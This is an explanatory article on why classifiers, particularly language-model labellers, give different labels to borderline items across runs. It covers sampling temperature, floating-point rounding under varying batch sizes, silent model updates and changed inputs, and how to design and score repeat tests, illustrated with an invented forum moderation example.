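# Judging the reliability of classifiers that give different answers on borderline cases

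## What it means for a classifier to be reliable near a category boundary

A classifier is a procedure that sorts items into categories, such as a spam filter or software that screens scans for tumours or posts for abuse. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, now do much of this work because users can describe the categories in plain words instead of training a new model. Most items are easy to place. A borderline item lies near the edge of a category, where competent judges may disagree about which side it belongs on, and a classifier may label it differently on different days. How much that matters depends on what the labels are for and which of several properties people mean by "reliable".

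### Scores, thresholds and written labels

A conventional trained classifier first computes a score for an item, usually between 0 and 1, then assigns a label by comparing the score with a threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual for the programming library scikit-learn, distinguishes prediction, such as estimating the chance of rain, from decision, such as whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold of 0.5 is often a bad choice. Doctors looking for tumours may prefer a much lower one, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test.

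OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a working system of this kind. The service scores content in 13 categories of harm and attaches a yes-or-no flag to each. It gave a frame from a war film 0.86 for violence, which it flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it did not. OpenAI warns customers that rules built on the scores may need adjusting because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. An upgrade could move a post's score from just above a customer's threshold to just below it.

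A language model can also classify messages by generating text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and a message, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict. A traditional safety classifier is not given the policy and instead learns to infer the boundary from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI found that traditional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the policy-reading model.

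A language model's written label also rests on a kind of score. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that a model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a number for every candidate token and converts those numbers into probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the leading candidate. Suppose the only candidates are "abusive" and "acceptable", and the number for "abusive" is higher by d. The probability of "abusive" is then 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). At a temperature of 1, this is 0.60 for a gap of 0.4 and 0.998 for a gap of 6. If a small change in the instructions lowers both gaps by 0.5, the first probability drops to 0.48, which flips the favoured label, while the second barely changes. This is why Camuffo and colleagues expect trivial changes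 of wording or layout to matter mostly near a boundary.

### A running example

A hypothetical online forum bans abusive language, which it defines as insulting or threatening language aimed at another user. The forum tests a trained classifier with a threshold of 0.5 and a language model that it runs 100 times on each message. The figures are invented.

| Message | Trained classifier's score | Trained classifier's label | Language model's "abusive" labels in 100 runs |
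|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a worthless idiot and everyone here wants you gone." | 0.97 | abusive | 100 |
| "Does anyone have the notes from Tuesday?" | 0.01 | acceptable | 0 |
| "Nice work, genius. You broke it again." | 0.54 | abusive | 60 |

The "genius" message is the borderline one because it is teasing between friends but a put-down from a stranger, and you can't tell which from the text alone.

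A *run* is one complete pass of a classifier over an item. The term is unclear unless the report states what stayed fixed and what could change. In the 100 runs above, the model version, instructions and temperature stayed the same, and only the random choice of tokens varied. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) defines a run as one execution of a whole workflow, including how many records the user submits at once. This broader definition is useful because the same models found fewer of the relevant papers when they received all the records at once than when they worked through separate files.

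The *label probability*, p, is the long-run share of runs in which an item receives a given label. For the "genius" message and the label "abusive", the language model's p is about 0.6. The *pair disagreement* is the probability that two independent runs disagree, which is 2p(1 − p), or about 0.48 here. The trained classifier gives the message a score of 0.54. If it always gives the same text the same score, it labels the message "abusive" every time, so its p is 1, not 0.54, however close the score is to the threshold.

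*Repeatability* is how closely one judge, human or machine, agrees with itself on the same item under the same conditions. The idea comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The entry *repeatability condition of measurement* in JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology lists the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats made over a short period. Under that entry, a condition is a repeatability condition only relative to a specified set of them. On the "genius" message, the trained classifier is perfectly repeatable but the language model is not.

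*Reproducibility* is agreement between different judges, or different trained models, on the same item. If the forum bought a second language model and it labelled the "genius" message acceptable in 95 runs out of 100, that model would be fairly repeatable but would still disagree with the first more often than not. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) found this pattern in real labels, with five language models agreeing with one another less than each agreed with itself.

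*Set-up sensitivity* is how much the labels change when someone alters the wording, layout or another reasonable design choice. The forum could ask "Is this message abusive?" or paste in the full rule and ask whether the message breaks it. Both are reasonable, but the "genius" message might get a different answer to each.

*Validity* concerns whether the labels measure the category the user wants to measure. The forum's rule is about language aimed at another user, so a model that merely responds to rude words measures something else. *Accuracy* is the share of labels that match a set of reference labels, which usually come from people. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), distinguishes the two and calls for evidence of validity first, because without it a high accuracy figure may reflect success at a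 related but different task. The reference labels may also be uncertain because, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, the true value may be unknown or contested. For the "genius" message, the reference might be a three-to-two vote among moderators.

*Calibration* is the match between stated or implied probabilities and observed frequencies, measured against a named target. Suppose the trained classifier scores 100 messages near 0.54, and the target is the majority verdict of five moderators. The scores are calibrated if the majority finds about 54 of the messages abusive. The same scores may not be calibrated against a different target. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, asked seven language models to label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, and in some conditions to state their confidence.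 The stated confidence tracked agreement with the model's own repeated outputs more closely than agreement with human labels.

Other writers use some of these words differently. AAPOR uses "reliability" to mean something close to repeatability, and "sensitivity" for changes in either wording or model. In medicine, "sensitivity" means the share of true cases that a test finds.

### How the properties come apart

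A classifier can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. Suppose the forum's trained classifier has in effect learned to look for insulting words. It labels "I felt like such an idiot in that meeting" abusive every time, although the writer insults nobody else. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, makes the same point with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Agreement among several judges doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because, as Harvey and colleagues note, annotators can all misread a concept in the same way.

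A classifier can also give inconsistent labels while its label probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a language model's label probability is 0.6 for each of 100 borderline messages, and the moderators, by majority, find 60 of them abusive. The model changes its label on nearly half of repeat runs, yet its label probabilities are calibrated to the moderators' verdicts. The variation carries usable information, but labelling from single runs wastes it. If the model's label on a given run is unrelated to the moderators' verdict within this group, a single run matches them 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while labelling all 100 messages abusive would match 60%. A forum might therefore sensibly keep the probability and stop acting on single runs.

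A classifier's overall results can stay stable while its labels for individual messages change from run to run. Suppose the forum's 1,000 daily messages consist of 200 clear violations, 700 harmless messages and 100 borderline ones with a label probability of 0.5, and that the moderators also split the borderline ones evenly. Each run flags about 250 messages, give or take five, with an accuracy of about 95%. Two runs would look almost identical on those figures, even though about 50 of the 100 borderline messages would change label between them. Figalová and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran GPT-5.4 twice on 1,131 records under nominally identical conditions. Each run kept between 42% and 45% of the records and found between 82% and 83% of the 316 papers that proved eligible. But the runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible papers that only one run kept.

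A classifier can also give consistent answers under one set of instructions but different answers under another. For the "genius" message, the short question might yield "abusive" in 100 of 100 runs and the full rule "acceptable" in 100 of 100. Repeating either version alone would not reveal the disagreement. Reiter and colleagues tested this by running each model three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model saw tweets singly or in batches of six, whether it judged the two categories together, and whether it had to state its confidence. They measured agreement with kappa, a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 against the human majority. All seven models showed that order. Asking for a confidence figure raised the share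 of tweets marked offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

Some tests find less instability. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, label randomly chosen posts under progressively more detailed versions of a moderation policy. Between 95% and 96% of posts kept the same label throughout. This is compatible with the earlier result because most random posts are probably easy to label, whereas the tweets were contested enough for the estimated share of hate speech to range from 14.5% to 53.0% depending on model and design. An average over ordinary posts therefore mostly reflects easy cases, and the few per cent whose labels changed may well include most of the borderline ones.

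### Totals, rankings and single cases

The kind of reliability a classifier needs depends on how it is used. AAPOR declines to set universal thresholds and ties the standard to the task, and the forum's possible uses show why.

A classifier's user might only need a total, such as the share of messages each month that break the rule. Random flips on borderline messages then largely cancel, so repeatability on single items matters little, but errors that lean one way do not cancel. Reiter and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in an estimate of the share of offensive tweets. With sampling error alone, the 95% interval extended 1.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. Adding run-to-run variation widened this to 1.6 points, then the choice of task design to 11.1, and the choice of model to 12.8. Someone who needs a total should therefore put far more effort into testing alternative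 wordings and models than into repeat runs.

Classifier errors can also distort comparisons between totals. Camuffo and colleagues, drawing on work in econometrics, warn that a model with 95% accuracy can still badly distort an analysis if its errors correlate with the variables under study. Suppose two sections of the forum each have 1,000 messages, 100 of them abusive. In one section the classifier wrongly flags 50 harmless messages, and in the other it misses 50 abusive ones. Accuracy is 95% in both, but the reported rates of abuse are 15% and 5%, when the true rate in each section is 10%.

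Rankings can be accurate despite a good deal of error in the labels. If the forum wanted to rank several chatbots by how often they produce abusive replies, a classifier that was equally too strict with all of them could still put them in the right order. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found in tests of search engines that the rankings stayed fairly stable even when the labels on individual documents differed drastically. But *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 head-to-head contests between nine systems, and the rankings fell short of the agreement that the study had required in advance, even without the worst judge. The judges' median kappa with human votes was only 0.217. With only nine systems, the rank correlation could not distinguish random errors from errors that favoured particular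 systems. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, most changes in rank happen among systems of similar ability, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between.

Deciding one person's case is the most demanding use, because errors can't cancel out within a single case. If the forum suspends the person who wrote the "genius" message, a correct monthly total or 95% accuracy across all labels doesn't show that this decision was right. Even a disagreement rate measured item by item is an average, and it can mislead about the items that matter. The two GPT-5.4 runs differed on 8.3% of records. If the runs were independent, they would disagree at most half the time on any item with two possible labels, so roughly 188 records or more, about one in six, could have gone either way. An individual needs to know whether their own case is one of these, and an overall rate doesn't contain that information.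 *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) accordingly focuses on the trustworthiness of each decision rather than the average quality of a panel of language-model judges. It adapts a method from manufacturing that separates variation in the items from variation in the measuring system and in repeated measurements.

The consequences of an error matter as much as the statistics in deciding how reliable a classifier must be. A wrong flag that only sends a message to a moderator is easy to correct, so modest repeatability may be enough. A permanent ban is harder to undo, so the label should stay the same across repeat runs and reasonable rewordings, and the classifier must measure the right thing in the first place. OpenAI tells users of its moderation service to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Camuffo and colleagues go further for hiring,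 performance evaluation and clinical diagnosis, where they would use a language model's labels only as advice, if at all, and under strict human oversight.

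## Why the same item gets different labels on different runs

A label can change between runs because the model chooses words at random, rounding varies inside the server, the model changes without notice, or the text that reaches the model changes. It makes sense to rule these causes out in that order, because each is easier to see once the earlier ones have been ruled out.

### Random choice of words

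Software called a decoder picks each token by a random draw, weighted by the model's probabilities. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that sampled output is therefore repeatable if the model, input, settings, numerical conditions and state of the generator are all the same. Customers of a commercial service rarely control all of these.

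Temperature is the setting to test first. Take two messages on the forum. For message A, the model's score for "abusive" exceeds its score for "acceptable" by 0.02, and for message B by 2. The formula given earlier, 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), yields these figures:

| Temperature | A: probability of "abusive" | A: pair disagreement | B: probability of "abusive" | B: pair disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
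| 1 | 0.505 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | above 0.999 | almost 0 |

A pair disagreement of 0.21 on message B is expected behaviour rather than a fault, because a temperature of 1 produces that much disagreement by design even though the model clearly favours "abusive". Lowering the temperature quickly makes the labels for message B more consistent but has little effect on those for message A. At a temperature of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, both messages then get "abusive" every time.

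### Rounding and other people's traffic

In practice, message A may still get different labels on different runs at temperature 0, partly because of how computers add. They store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each step. Suppose a computer kept three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result, and a model's scores depend on many long sums.

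The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling. Servers group requests that arrive together into a batch, because the chips that run language models (GPUs) work more efficiently that way. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up whole sums on its own. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their number can change how the sums are rounded, even though their messages aren't used to compute anyone else's answer.

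*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives this account and rejects a common explanation, that answers vary because cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also return the same answers. The answers look random to each customer because no customer controls the other requests.

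Suppose, for illustration, that a change in batch size shifts the gap between the two scores by 0.03 towards "acceptable". Message A's gap goes from 0.02 to −0.01, so greedy decoding switches its label to "acceptable". Message B's gap goes from 2 to 1.97, and its label stays the same. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the same shift would barely change the probability of "abusive" for either message, which would fall from 0.505 to 0.498 for A and from 0.881 to 0.878 for B. Greedy decoding therefore removes the random draw, but a tiny numerical difference can still change the label when the scores are nearly tied.

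Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar test on a smaller model. Over 50 trials with varying batch sizes, one prompt produced three or four different outputs with the normal software and only one with batch-invariant routines. The batch-invariant routines do, however, make the server slower.

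### Which items rounding affects

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) studied token probabilities rather than the generated text. They ran ten exam questions 50 times each alongside other randomly chosen questions, using four models, four types of chip and batch sizes from 2 to 16. At every step, they recorded how much the probability of each of the ten most likely tokens varied between runs. About 90% of these probabilities had a range below 0.01%, and about 1% had a range that reached 5%. The large variations occurred when a token's probability was between about 0.2 and 0.8, and variation was negligible near 0 and 1.

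The scores moved by similar amounts across the range, so the difference comes from converting scores into probabilities. With two labels at a temperature of 1, a small shift in the gap between their scores changes a label's probability p by about p(1 − p) times the shift. That is a quarter of the shift at p = 0.5 and one five-hundredth at p = 0.998. Two sampled runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the items that sampling flips most often are also the ones whose probabilities are most sensitive to rounding.

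The pattern held for all the models and chips in the study, including versions of one model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could therefore use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how sensitive the results are to rounding. But they tested only models small enough to fit on one chip, using English exam questions and one 16-bit number format.

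How much a model's output varies between runs depends heavily on the number format it computes in. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the widely used 16-bit format BF16, which stores 1.00012 as 1, with a more precise 16-bit format, FP16, and the 32-bit format FP32. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In one BF16 example, the two likeliest next words on one set-up were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. On another set-up, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Because greedy decoding always picks the likeliest word, the two answers diverged from that point.

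It isn't clear which batch sizes produce the least variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. The two teams didn't measure quite the same thing, since Fu's team repeated runs at a given batch size and Yuan's team compared set-ups with different numbers of GPUs. An evaluator should test the batch sizes that the real service will use.

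### When the model reasons before it labels

Reasoning models have more chances to vary between runs than models that answer with one word, because they first write hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each of 500 tokens had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of differing between two runs, the runs would differ somewhere 39% of the time. On the "genius" message, one run might start by calling the remark sarcastic and another by calling it playful, and the reasoning that follows might then lead to different labels.

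Yuan and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model a standard set of maths problems and compared its answers across the 12 set-ups. In BF16, the text diverged on more than 90% of the problems, often near the beginning. In FP32, it diverged on 2.2%, usually much later. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across set-ups was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The 9-point figure is rough because each answer is worth 3.3 points, but the standard deviation was only 1.7 points for a comparable model that didn't reason at length.

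Reasoning also makes the probability of the final label misleading. Suppose 60% of a model's chains of reasoning conclude that the "genius" message is abusive, and the model then gives the label matching each chain's conclusion a probability of 0.99. The model looks almost certain in any one run, but the probability of the "abusive" label across many runs is only about 0.6. Estimating exposure from a single run therefore has to take into account the tokens in the reasoning as well as the label token.

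*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) separates how rounding affects a classifier from how it affects the text being classified. The study used activation probes, which are small trained classifiers that read a language model's internal numbers. Developers use them to monitor models for misuse or deception. Khatri trained 768 probes on three language models to recognise either spam or the sentiment of film reviews, then changed the batch size or number format and checked whether each probe still gave the same verdict on the same item.

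Verdicts changed far more often between runs when the model had generated different text. When the probes read the model's state at the end of the original message, 0.076% of verdicts changed. Khatri also let the model continue writing and had the probes read its state at the 20th new token. There, 0.15% of verdicts changed if the two runs had produced matching text, and 12.9% changed if the text had diverged. In FP32, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. In BF16, changing the batch size altered the model's first new token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token a quarter of the texts no longer matched.

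Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy, just as with the forum's daily totals. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points. Both tasks were fairly easy and the batches were small. Khatri expects probes used for safety to be more sensitive because more of their items lie near the boundary.

### An audit of shared services

Many evaluators can't control batch sizes or number formats because they use a shared endpoint, an address where a provider serves the same model to many customers. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set out to test whether a language model could predict from a partly finished solution whether the final answer would be right, but they ended up auditing such endpoints. They first had to establish that the model's readings were consistent, so they preregistered tests and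 fixed every threshold before collecting the data. The readings failed these tests in both campaigns, so Zhu and Zhang never reached their original question.

In the main test of the first campaign, one model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, Qwen3.7-plus at temperature 0, read between a quarter and all of each solution and answered with a single letter whether the result would be correct. The measurement was the probability it assigned to that letter. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements. They required the median change in probability to be at most 0.03, and the median rank correlation between the first and second orderings of the four solutions to be at least 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median change was 0.007, within the limit, but the median rank correlation was only 0.40.

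These results are compatible because most of the solutions were nearly tied. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was nothing to rank. The smallest gap between two solutions' scores on a problem was typically about 0.0000000003, roughly 20 million times smaller than the usual change between repeats. Even a score that barely changes between repeats can therefore produce a different ranking, just as it can produce a different label when it is almost exactly at a threshold.

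In the second campaign, the model ranked ten candidate solutions per request. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 of these requests and resent the same bytes at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to be identical, but only 78% were. The usual technical checks revealed no problem. Every request got a valid reply, and the model name and other details returned with the replies never changed.

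The researchers had assumed that something changed overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. They had decided in advance to treat a gap of less than 0.03 between same-day and next-day agreement as noise, and a gap of 0.10 or more as a real effect of the day. They later repeated the test over five more days, tried four providers, and ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own hardware with batch-invariant software.

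| Test | Share of rankings that were identical |
|---|---|
| Qwen, two days: same day / different days | 0.805 / 0.800 |
| Qwen, five later days: same day / different days | 0.815 / 0.810 |
| DeepSeek, same day | 0.879 |
| OpenAI, same day | 0.850 |
| Qwen, measured again, same day | 0.775 |
| Mistral, same day | 0.740 |
| Own hardware, no other traffic | 0.987 |
| Own hardware, eight other streams of requests | 0.893 |

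The figures for the shared services are medians. Waiting a day made no difference, so the disagreement was already there within a single afternoon. But same-day agreement in the five-day test ranged from 0.780 to 0.825, and Zhu and Zhang could not have predicted the worst day from anything they recorded.

Some providers return a system fingerprint, a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind a reply, but the fingerprints didn't explain why replies differed. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day's test, and replies with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than the rest. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet 12% of the rankings still differed. Mistral and Qwen returned no fingerprints.

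The results from their own hardware tell us the most about the cause. Adding traffic raised disagreement from 1.3% to 10.7%, back to the level of the shared services. This fits the explanation that varying batch sizes cause the disagreement, except that batch-invariant software should have prevented it. Thinking Machines Lab produced 1,000 identical texts with such software, so it can work, and the safest conclusion is that evaluators need to test it under realistic load. These figures exclude malformed replies, and counting those as disagreements lowers agreement to 92.8% without traffic and 83.0% with it.

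Zhu and Zhang acknowledge limits to their findings. They used one kind of arithmetic problem, and their design created the near-ties in the first campaign. The test on their own hardware covered one model and one pattern of traffic. It shows that traffic can cause this much instability, but not that it does so on the shared services, whose workings outsiders can't observe.

A ranking of ten candidates is also much more likely to change between runs than a single label, because it contains 45 pairs and one swap makes the whole ranking count as different. In the replay where only 78% of the rankings matched, the model chose the same best candidate 95% of the time and put 98.6% of the pairs in the same order. The disagreement rate for single labels will probably be closer to the 1.4% for pairs than to the 22% for whole rankings, with most disagreements on borderline items.

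### Silent changes of model

OpenAI has announced that it will keep upgrading its moderation model, as mentioned earlier, so the model can change while its name stays the same. Other changes are harder to notice. In 2025 Anthropic offered aliases, short names that pointed to the newest version of a model, and typically updated them within a week of a release. It advised customers to use full version names in finished products. Anthropic says that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same under a full version name, but that the software around the model, including safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens, can change and occasionally alters its behaviour slightly.

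An outsider can detect some of these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and compares the probabilities returned. The method can detect a single step of further training despite the numerical noise, but it only works if the provider reveals the probabilities, and many don't.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes to a model by using inputs on which two or more tokens tie for most likely. Suppose a change shifts the gap between two tied tokens' logits by 0.03. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the favoured token rises from 0.50 to only 0.51. At 0.1 it rises to 0.57, and at 0.01 to 0.95, which a few dozen repeats would reveal. An input with one clearly most likely token would not reveal the change. The method worked on 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers, at a thirtieth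 of the cost of the best alternative that also uses only the model's output.

The same sensitivity makes borderline items useful for detecting that a model has changed, but not for measuring how much. After a small update, the "genius" message might switch from mostly "abusive" to mostly "acceptable" while every clear case keeps its label. A forum that retrains its own classifier knows the model has changed, but it faces the same problem, often on a larger scale.

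### Changed inputs

Sometimes the model gives a different answer because its input has changed, even though the moderator sees the same message. The forum's software might send the "genius" message together with the five previous messages in the thread, the writer's record of past warnings and the current text of the rules. If someone adds a friendly reply between two runs, the model has evidence in the second run that it didn't have in the first.

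Hydari and Iqbal list several reasons the same item can get different labels. The software may retrieve different documents, carry over something from an earlier conversation, or consult a database or web page that has changed since the last run. A time-out may trigger a retry with different instructions, or a reply in an unexpected format may cause the software to process the item differently. Setting a random seed prevents none of this. Even small changes in wording or layout can alter a label, so two runs are not equivalent if their prompts begin with different automatic date stamps.

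Settings can also fail to reach the model. In one of Zhu and Zhang's abandoned tests, an instruction to turn off the model's reasoning never made it into the requests. All 100 replies hit the length limit, and none contained a usable ranking. Zhu and Zhang also found four cases in which a provider's service didn't behave as documented, including one where it ignored a limit on output length. The reliable record is therefore the request actually sent, along with the raw reply, because the configuration file shows only what someone intended to send.

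### Finding the source

An evaluator can separate the sources of variation by changing one thing at a time. The evaluator first saves the exact requests for a set of items that includes many borderline ones. The first three comparisons below resend those saved requests, and the last has the live software rebuild them. The figures, invented for the forum, show the share of 200 mostly borderline messages whose label differs between two runs.

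| Comparison | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saved requests, usual temperature, same hour | Sampling and rounding together | 18% |
| Saved requests, temperature 0, same hour | Rounding, without sampling | 3% |
| Saved requests, temperature 0, a week apart | Rounding plus any change of model | 3% |
| Requests rebuilt by the live software, temperature 0, same hour | Rounding plus changed inputs | 11% |

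The drop from 18% to 3% suggests that sampling is the main source of the label changes. The evaluator should confirm that the service applied the temperature setting, since one provider that Zhu and Zhang tried rejected 0 and accepted only 0.6. A single pair of runs also can't show how much the 3% varies from one pair to the next, so the evaluator should do several runs on each day before comparing it with the figure for runs a week apart.

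Rounding probably causes the remaining 3%, but the evaluator can't be sure of this on a shared endpoint, because the provider may be running several versions of its software at once. If the service returns token probabilities, the evaluator can check whether the flips occur where two tokens were nearly tied, either at the label or in the reasoning before it. A flip at temperature 0 despite a wide gap between the top two tokens suggests another cause. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can test for rounding more directly by running the requests one at a time, then under heavy traffic, and then in FP32.

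In this example, the week-apart figure gives no sign of a new model. The rise from 3% to 11% when the live software rebuilds the requests means the inputs are changing. Comparing the saved and rebuilt requests line by line will show where they differ.

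## How to run a repeat test and measure agreement

A repeat test gives a classifier the same items several times under fixed conditions and counts how often the labels change. The result depends on the choice of items, the number of runs and the summary statistic, as well as on the classifier. The example throughout is an imaginary model whose label probability is 0.99 or 0.01 on the forum's clear messages and 0.5 on every borderline one. Two runs of this model therefore disagree on about 2% of the clear messages and 50% of the borderline ones.

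### Choosing the items

A test set should contain a much larger share of borderline items than ordinary traffic does. If a tenth of the forum's messages are borderline, a random sample of 100 contains about ten of them, and the disagreement rate between two runs on those ten has a standard error of 16 percentage points. With 200 borderline messages, the standard error is 3.5 points.

An evaluator who oversamples borderline items should report results for borderline and clear items separately. Suppose disagreement is 50% on borderline messages and 2% on clear ones. A test set with 200 of each would show overall disagreement of 26%, but if only 10% of the forum's real traffic is borderline, the expected rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 7%.

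Evaluators can find borderline items using moderators' split votes, scores close to a trained classifier's threshold, or a pilot run. If they use a pilot, they should sort the items into strata before the main test and leave the pilot's labels out of the results. Otherwise, the sorting can exaggerate the difference between strata. In Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models each chose the better of two answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task. Yagubyan had deliberately picked answers of similar quality. The share of runs that went against the majority verdict averaged 2.9% on 14 "easy" tasks and 23.6% on 15 "hard" ones, but Yagubyan had sorted the tasks by that same share, which guaranteed a gap. The distortion is probably small with 50 runs per task, but it would be severe with three. If every item had a label probability of 0.9, 27% of them would still get mixed results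 in three runs. The pairwise disagreement rate among those items would be 67%, although the true rate for every item is 18%.

Existing data sometimes contain an accidental repeat test. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), about 15,000 child-welfare records appeared in two separate data extractions, so the model classified them twice with the same prompts and settings. Such a test is large and takes little extra work, but its share of borderline records is no higher than in the files as a whole.

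### Running the test

The evaluator fixes the model version, the full text of the request, the temperature, the limits on reasoning and output length, and the number of items per request, then saves the exact requests. Each run needs a fresh session, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025), for example, used five independent requests for each text. It also helps to finish one pass over all the items before starting the next, so that a brief problem with the service doesn't affect every run of the same item.

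Caching can make a classifier look more repeatable than it is, because a provider may store an answer and return it when an identical request arrives. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four language models as judges of other models' answers, ten times each at temperature 0. Ayyagari didn't disable caching and so treats the measured disagreement as a lower bound. It is best to turn the cache off, if the provider allows it. Adding a random string to each request also works, but it changes the input, so the result will include a little set-up sensitivity.

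### Refusals and unreadable answers

The evaluator should keep every raw output, including refusals, labels that aren't on the list and replies that stop before the verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable because its replies ran on until they hit the 4,096-token limit. Requiring a fixed format with a separate field for the verdict almost eliminated the problem. But a fixed format can change how a model reasons, so the test should use the format the live system will use.

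Researchers differ in how they handle outputs without a valid label. Sharma and colleagues put invented labels into a category called "Others". *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) counts unreadable answers as incorrect, which makes sense for measuring accuracy but doesn't determine whether two runs agree. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) pooled all missing verdicts into one category. They warn that this makes their reliability figures an upper bound, because two missing verdicts count as agreement.

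The treatment of unreadable replies can change the disagreement rate a good deal. Suppose ten runs on the "genius" message produce six "abusive" labels, two "acceptable" labels and two unreadable replies. If the evaluator drops the unreadable replies, 12 of the remaining 28 pairs of runs disagree, or 43%. If "unreadable" counts as a third label, 28 of 45 pairs disagree, or 62%. It is best to report both figures, along with the failure rate in each stratum.

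### Label shares and pair disagreement

Suppose an item gets one label B₁ times and the other B₀ times in B runs. The label share, B₁/B, estimates its label probability, p. Of the B(B − 1)/2 pairs of runs, B₀B₁ disagree, so the estimate of pair disagreement is 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)). *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses this estimator to compare models trained on different samples of data, and it works equally well for repeat runs of one model. If three of five runs label an item "abusive", the estimate is 0.60. Using the label share as p in 2p(1 − p) would give 0.48, which is too low on average, by a factor of (B − 1)/B. The mean of the pair disagreement estimates in a stratum estimates the chance that two runs disagree on an item drawn from it at random.

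Papers define "flip rate" differently. Ayyagari uses it for pair disagreement, the chance that two runs give different labels. Yagubyan uses it for the share of runs that go against the majority, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses it for the share of items whose verdict changes when two answers swap places. For an item with a label probability of 0.6, Yagubyan's measure is 40% and pair disagreement is 48%. Yagubyan reports an average flip rate of 13.6% and describes it as one verdict in seven changing on a re-run, but the chance that two runs differ could be anywhere from 13.6% to about 24%.

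### How many runs

An evaluator who only needs the average disagreement rate should run many items twice instead of a few items many times. With a budget of 1,000 requests and a test set in which a fifth of the items are borderline, two runs on each of 500 items would estimate the imaginary model's average rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Ten runs on each of 100 items would give a standard error of 2.0 points.

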